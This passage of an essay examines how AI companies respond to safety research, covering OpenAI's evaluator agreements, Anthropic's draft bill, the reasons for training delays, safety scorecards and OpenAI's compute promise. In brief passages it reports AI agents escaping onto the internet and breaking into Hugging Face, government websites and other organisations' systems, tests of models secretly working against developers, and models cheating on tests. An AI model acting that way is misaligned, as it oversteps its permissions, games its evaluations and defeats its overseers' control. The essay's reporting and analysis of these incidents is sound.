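| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research | Test whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it can interview |
| Transluce | Examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
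| Goodfire | Study what happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These are real investigations by capable groups. Still, Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* argues that the assessors have far less access than an employee. They cannot read the company's internal chat, and none of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI must approve each member of the team. Apollo cannot publish something an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can at least report the refusal.

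Altman had promised employee-like access in September, and the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October said the new terms were a retreat from that promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why auditors still had to negotiate for small improvements in access after Altman's public commitment. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different promise, under an accord on superintelligence with the White House. Some of the limits have an innocent reason, because an evaluator who visits several developers could carry valuable secrets between them. But a company can give the same reason when it is hiding something embarrassing, and outsiders often cannot tell which motive is the real one.

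METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, in line with its usual policy. It is less clear who pays the other assessors, though Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks a lot like contracting. An evaluator that refuses payment is still not fully independent, because the company can decline to invite it back. METR notes in a footnote to its report that its work depends on strong relationships with companies.

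In the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, Conrad Stosz of Transluce said the companies wanted to set the terms of the audits and pick the auditors themselves. Stosz used to run the US government's centre for testing AI models, and he said the companies were not asking for more oversight from it. Amodei's November essay partly answers this objection by asking for a law that requires embedded evaluators, and for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations that they license.

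### Anthropic's draft bill

While Amodei was calling publicly for a slower pace, Anthropic was privately showing members of Congress a draft law that would have made it hard for the government to impose one. Politico reported on the draft on 16 October, and all 37 pages became public three days later. The main provisions were as follows:

- Only the commerce secretary could ask for an order to halt a model, and only from one federal court in Washington.
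- The government would have to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.
- It would also have to prove that nothing less restrictive would work. The judge would not defer to its expertise.
- An order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove its case again to renew it.
- States could no longer require developers to publish safety plans, report incidents or undergo independent evaluation.

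The last provision would have overridden much of California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier. The draft also listed halting a dangerous model among the powers that states would lose. But no other clause took that power away, so as written the states would have kept it. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argued that Anthropic must have meant to remove it.

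Wiblin also questioned whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year would count as an imminent risk under the draft. If it did not, Anthropic would have been asking for a law too weak to deal with a danger its own head of alignment science took seriously.

Anthropic had an understandable reason for limiting federal power. The Trump administration had been hostile to Anthropic all year, and officials with broad discretion could use that discretion to punish the company instead of making AI safer. Wiblin accepts this but thinks it better supports leaving power with the states, or letting state attorneys general go to the same court.

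After an online outcry, Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft better, and the company said it would rewrite the part about state law. According to Wiblin, Anthropic's first concessions would have let states set standards for evaluators and make rules about "kill switches", but not halt the training or use of a model themselves. The November essay, as quoted in Mowshowitz's commentary, went further, saying that a federal law should be "primarily" a minimum standard and that states should be free to do more "in most areas". It also opposes weakening companies' legal liability for harm, and it would let the federal government block a model that crosses a danger threshold without adequate safeguards.

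If Anthropic supports a bill along these lines, public criticism will have moved the company from a position that suited it to one that could cost it a lot. But the essay does not specify whether states could go further on stopping a dangerous model, and it names no sponsor or text for the limits on pace. The October draft is more specific, and it shows what the company was willing to ask for when it did not expect the public to read the draft.

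### Why the companies slowed down

OpenAI's two halts followed incidents closely. The first came after the attack on Hugging Face, and the second within hours of its disclosure about government websites. Its staff had known since May that models were getting onto the internet, and METR had published dozens of similar cases, but OpenAI did not stop until one of them became a public scandal. This is strong evidence that incidents determined when it acted. The incidents do not explain why Google and Meta, which had smaller break-ins of their own, apparently did nothing comparable. Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into three organisations' systems in July, but it did not postpone any pretraining until the autumn, and it said no incident was responsible.

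Persuasion explains Anthropic's delay better. The company's leaders had worried about recursive self-improvement for years, METR's measurements suggested that it was under way, and senior staff were saying publicly that there was no plan to deal with it. Amodei's first essay linked to METR's investigation for its description of the rogue agents, so research shaped how he understood the incident. Coxon's influence is less certain. Amodei may already have been working on a 3,800-word essay when Coxon resigned, and Altman said that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. But Coxon made the worry much better known, and other employees could threaten to resign too. Staff had a clearer effect at OpenAI, where researchers' objections stopped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, though the government-website incidents had just made those objections much harder to ignore.

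The third explanation is that caution was good for business. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the largest developers were using safety to build a "moat" against smaller competitors and to look like the safest investment. This fits the contents of the draft bill, the companies' preference for choosing their own evaluators, and the timing of the essays, which came before and after the share sale. A law that applies only near the frontier would not affect most start-ups, but a start-up trying to reach the frontier would face the same requirements as Anthropic with far less money.

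Commercial motives, such as selling shares, explain the publicity around Anthropic's training delay better than they explain the delay itself. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month. Tech Trenches reports that this disclosure appeared among the risks, next to a warning that safety measures could slow the company down relative to competitors and cost it revenue. A company that wanted the delay to attract buyers would probably not have put it there. The filing date also shows that Anthropic made the decision at least five weeks before announcing it in the essay.

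However, the prospectus gives a partly commercial reason for the delay. Anthropic wanted to protect the new model's weights from theft, and those weights will be among its most valuable property. A company that cared only about profit might also improve its security before making something so expensive. The alignment work is harder to explain by profit alone, but Anthropic has not said how the six weeks divide between security and alignment.

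Outsiders also cannot confirm the six-week figure. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and large training runs can be delayed for ordinary engineering reasons. False statements in a prospectus carry legal penalties, so the company probably did postpone something. The 14-day rule is even harder to check, because Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. An embedded evaluator could compare the old schedule with the new one and inspect records of how each model was used. Amodei suggests that evaluators could judge which research is exempt, but he does not say that anyone is doing so yet.

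## Comparisons across many companies

DuPont, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic drew attention because they made large promises or had embarrassing failures, so they may be a poor guide to how companies usually respond to safety research. Several studies compare many companies, including some that rarely make the news. Most of these studies depend on what companies publish about themselves.

### Promises to the White House

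In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary promises about AI to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The government created no way to check whether the companies kept these promises.

In August 2025, Wang, Huang and colleagues published scores for all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in documents the companies had released by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

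The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%.

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Study risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about dangers | 53% |
| Attack their own models to find weaknesses | 35% |
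| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who find flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

The companies did best on promises that required little of them. All 16 described what their models could do, which also advertises the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared unpublished information about risks with the government.

The high score for labelling is partly inflated, because the researchers gave full marks to the half of the companies that made no models that produce audio or images. Those marks were worth 13% of the total, as much as Apple scored overall. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged 84%, and six of them help to run the industry's labelling standard.

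The average score for protecting weights has two possible values because Wang and colleagues give Palantir, a data-analysis company, zero in their text but full marks in their table. Both averages are low, but companies have a good reason to keep quiet about their security.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. The researchers suggest the promises already suited the first group's businesses better, and their figures support this. Six of the first seven belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, and averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, typical of the later group. Some later signatories mostly used other companies' models, so a promise to guard model weights made little sense for them. The first group's extra time probably doesn't explain the gap, since both groups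 had more than 15 months before the scoring.

### An independent rating

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates companies on a wider range of conduct. For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies, covering 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. The experts could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades.

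Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. No company got better than a D+ for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

The reviewers also criticised Meta and the three leaders for weakening earlier promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

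Mistral objected that the rating did not suit its way of developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases open models, which anyone can download and modify. The complaint has some merit, because one indicator covers whether a developer stops customers from training away a model's safeguards, which is very hard once customers have the weights. But Z.ai and Alibaba also release open models and were rated higher. Mistral also did not publish a full safety framework or answer the institute's survey, though it could have done both.

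Krishan (2026) makes a different criticism in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, that Anthropic ranked first while facing questions about whether the US military had used its technology in an attack that killed around 120 girls at an Iranian school. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used it. The reviewers criticised Anthropic's military work but still gave it the best grade for current harms, a B−. They chose their own weights and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the military work counted.

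The institute also has its own policy views. One indicator it uses to grade companies is whether they endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. One of the seven reviewers runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. These views probably affect the grades only slightly, but a company can lose credit for disagreeing about policy as well as for careless conduct.

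### What public documents cannot show

*AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) described five companies' participation in the survey for the previous edition as a win for transparency. Five companies also answered in 2026, but xAI was no longer among them, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, but they could not tell whether it lacked one or had not disclosed it, a problem that extends beyond this survey.

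The Future of Life Institute acknowledges this difficulty and says it has to assume that official reports are truthful. A company that runs two safety tests and publishes both can therefore score higher than one that runs ten and publishes none. If companies care about their scores, the easiest way to improve them is to write more documents. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even when other conduct worked against it. Meta, for example, earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

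Researchers can avoid some of this by testing the models themselves. In December 2026, Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, launched a tracker that compares models on 17 tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports how often models cheated to get a better score. The rates were 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But a different Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, was the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in what it read. A single grade for Google does not show that difference. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the index does not certify how safely a particular model behaves in use.

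Tests of models cannot show whether a company protects its model weights or lets safety staff delay a release. Developers can also train their models to do well on a public test, as IBM could have done with the portraits of politicians.

Neither kind of score shows whether a promise changed what a company did. Wang and colleagues scored the companies once, after they had signed, so a high score may reflect things a company was already doing. A better study would score companies before and after they made a promise, and compare them with similar companies that never made it. Such companies would be hard to find in this case, because most of the obvious candidates signed. The researchers suggest that companies should report what they changed because of a promise, perhaps six months after making it. That would help, though companies would be tempted to credit the promise with changes they would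 have made anyway.

### The subjects companies study

Published papers give some idea of what company researchers work on, or at least what their employers let them publish. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies and six American universities. They used an AI model to help identify 1,178 about safety and reliability. The companies increasingly focused on work done before a model's release, mainly testing the model and training it to behave as intended.

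The researchers then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risks in everyday use, such as misinformation, medical advice, persuasion and copyright. Only 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI and 6% of the universities' matched.

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, since a company has little reason to publicise harm from its own products. But universities, which have no such products to protect, neglected these subjects almost as much, perhaps partly because companies rarely share their records of how people use their models. The researchers also blame the belief that the greatest danger lies in the model itself, which they trace to philosophers of existential risk.

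The breakdown by topic fits the commercial explanation better than the totals do. Papers on made-up facts and coding errors were 1.6% of the companies' output, twice the universities' share. Papers on misinformation were 0.5%, about a third of the universities' share. Paying customers complain when a model gets things wrong, whereas misinformation mostly hurts other people. Only about six company papers mentioned terms such as sycophancy, persuasion or addictiveness, in a period that ended a month before OpenAI released the update that made its model flatter users.

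These are small numbers from a crude search. The search would miss papers that used different words, and the database seems to leave out OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, one of the most cited in the field.

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked more directly at motives. They sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 by subject. For each subject, they asked whether the work would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful.

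Research on making better use of human feedback accounted for 39% of the papers, and it makes a chatbot more helpful almost at once. Interpretability accounted for 24%, although its commercial value is less obvious. It may impress recruits, but it could also encourage governments to demand explanations that companies would struggle to give. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, so Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may explain this work better than incentives that every company shares.

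They identified three subjects with few or no papers that companies also had little reason to take up:

- Building deliberately misaligned models to study how they behave (one paper).
- Designing AI systems that are safe from the start, for example with mathematical proofs (two papers).
- Preventing harm that arises when AI systems interact (no papers).

The last gap looks more serious now that OpenAI's agents have worked together to break into Hugging Face. More published research might not have prevented the break-in, but the incident gave OpenAI a strong commercial reason to study a subject that had offered it little reward in 2024. A company's incentives can therefore change quickly after an accident.

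The mapping leaves out unpublished work, and this omission matters most for defences that attackers could learn from. Its account of incentives also rests on the researchers' judgement. Someone who already knows what a company published can usually think of a commercial reason for it. Rodrik makes this complaint about explanations based on interests.

### What persuades managers

Other researchers have asked the people who do this work inside companies about it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. "Responsible AI" is a broad label for work on fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. The review covers many companies that use AI as well as those that develop it.

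Before 2022, few of the practitioners in these studies knew the free software tools for measuring bias, while many now use them. Companies have also created specialist jobs and written internal rules. But more than 120 of the studies reported that companies gave the work a lower priority than building and releasing products. Senior managers were especially likely to object when the work would cost money or delay a launch.

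Practitioners described four ways to win managers over: making the work easier, arguing that it would protect profits and reputation in the long run, showing that customers wanted it, and pointing to a law. The last two could be very effective. In two studies, work on explaining models' decisions gained support once managers could see that customers were asking for it. Laws helped even before they took effect, particularly in companies with an established legal department.

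All four arguments appeal to a company's interests, and none depends on convincing managers that a danger is serious. This counts against the view that good evidence is enough on its own, though evidence of harm may be what led the customers to ask or the legislators to act. Practitioners may also know which argument they used without knowing what determined the company's decision. Several of the studies warn that managers who accept arguments about profit may adopt only the measures that are profitable.

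Academic tools often go unused because they do not suit practitioners' work. More than 100 of the studies described tools and guidelines as too general. A guideline may call for fairness without explaining how to achieve it when choosing data or defining the problem. Most fairness software measures a finished model's answers, although much of the bias enters earlier, when people collect and label the data. A bank also needs different checks from a hospital because it has to follow lending law. Researchers often test their tools without the deadlines and existing software that practitioners have to work with.

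Some tools are also hard to understand. In one study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without knowing what the measures meant, then picked some to justify their model. Deng and colleagues found more promise in tools that researchers design with their future users. For example, ten practitioners helped design Farsight, which lets people spot possible harms while building a prototype. But only 19 of the 161 studies proposed something made for a particular industry, product or stage of development.

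The evidence is mostly interviews, typically with a few dozen people. People who agree to talk about responsible AI probably care about it more than their colleagues do. Only nine of the studies included participants from Asia, and only two used controlled experiments. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft makes one of the fairness toolkits. The findings also concern bias and transparency more than the extreme risks that frontier developers discuss, so managers at those companies may respond to different arguments.

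### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

Practitioners in these studies often said they had too few people and too little time. Outsiders can seldom measure such shortages, but OpenAI made an unusually specific promise in July 2023, when it created a "superalignment" team to work out within four years how to control AI much more capable than people. The company said it would give the team 20% of its computing power, as the entrepreneur Liron Shapira noted at the time in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*.

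OpenAI never gave its long-term safety team the computing power it had promised, according to half a dozen people who spoke to Fortune (2024). They said the company's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips. In May 2024 the team's two heads, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", Fortune (2024) reported that week. By August at least eight more of the company's long-term safety researchers had left, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, according to a later Fortune (2024) article.

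The promise was also vague. It covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, not of what it might have later. Quartz reported that, according to one person familiar with the team, the company never made clear whether this meant 20% in each of four years or 5% a year. OpenAI has since said the promise was to safety research in general, not to that team.

The amount a company owes its safety team depends heavily on how its promise is read. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power when it makes the promise and 300 a year later. It owes the team 20 units, or 6.7% of the new total, on the generous reading, but only 5 units, or 1.7%, on the narrow one. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* summarises a *New Yorker* investigation that put the team's actual share at 1–2%. If OpenAI's computing power grew that fast, the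 company could claim it kept the narrow version of its promise while giving the team a small fraction of what most people thought it had offered.

None of this lowered OpenAI's score on the promises it made to the White House that same month. The computing promise was not one of them, and Wang and colleagues used only the companies' own documents, not press reports or leaks. OpenAI therefore ranked first of 16 companies for a period when, according to former staff, the company was putting new products ahead of safety.
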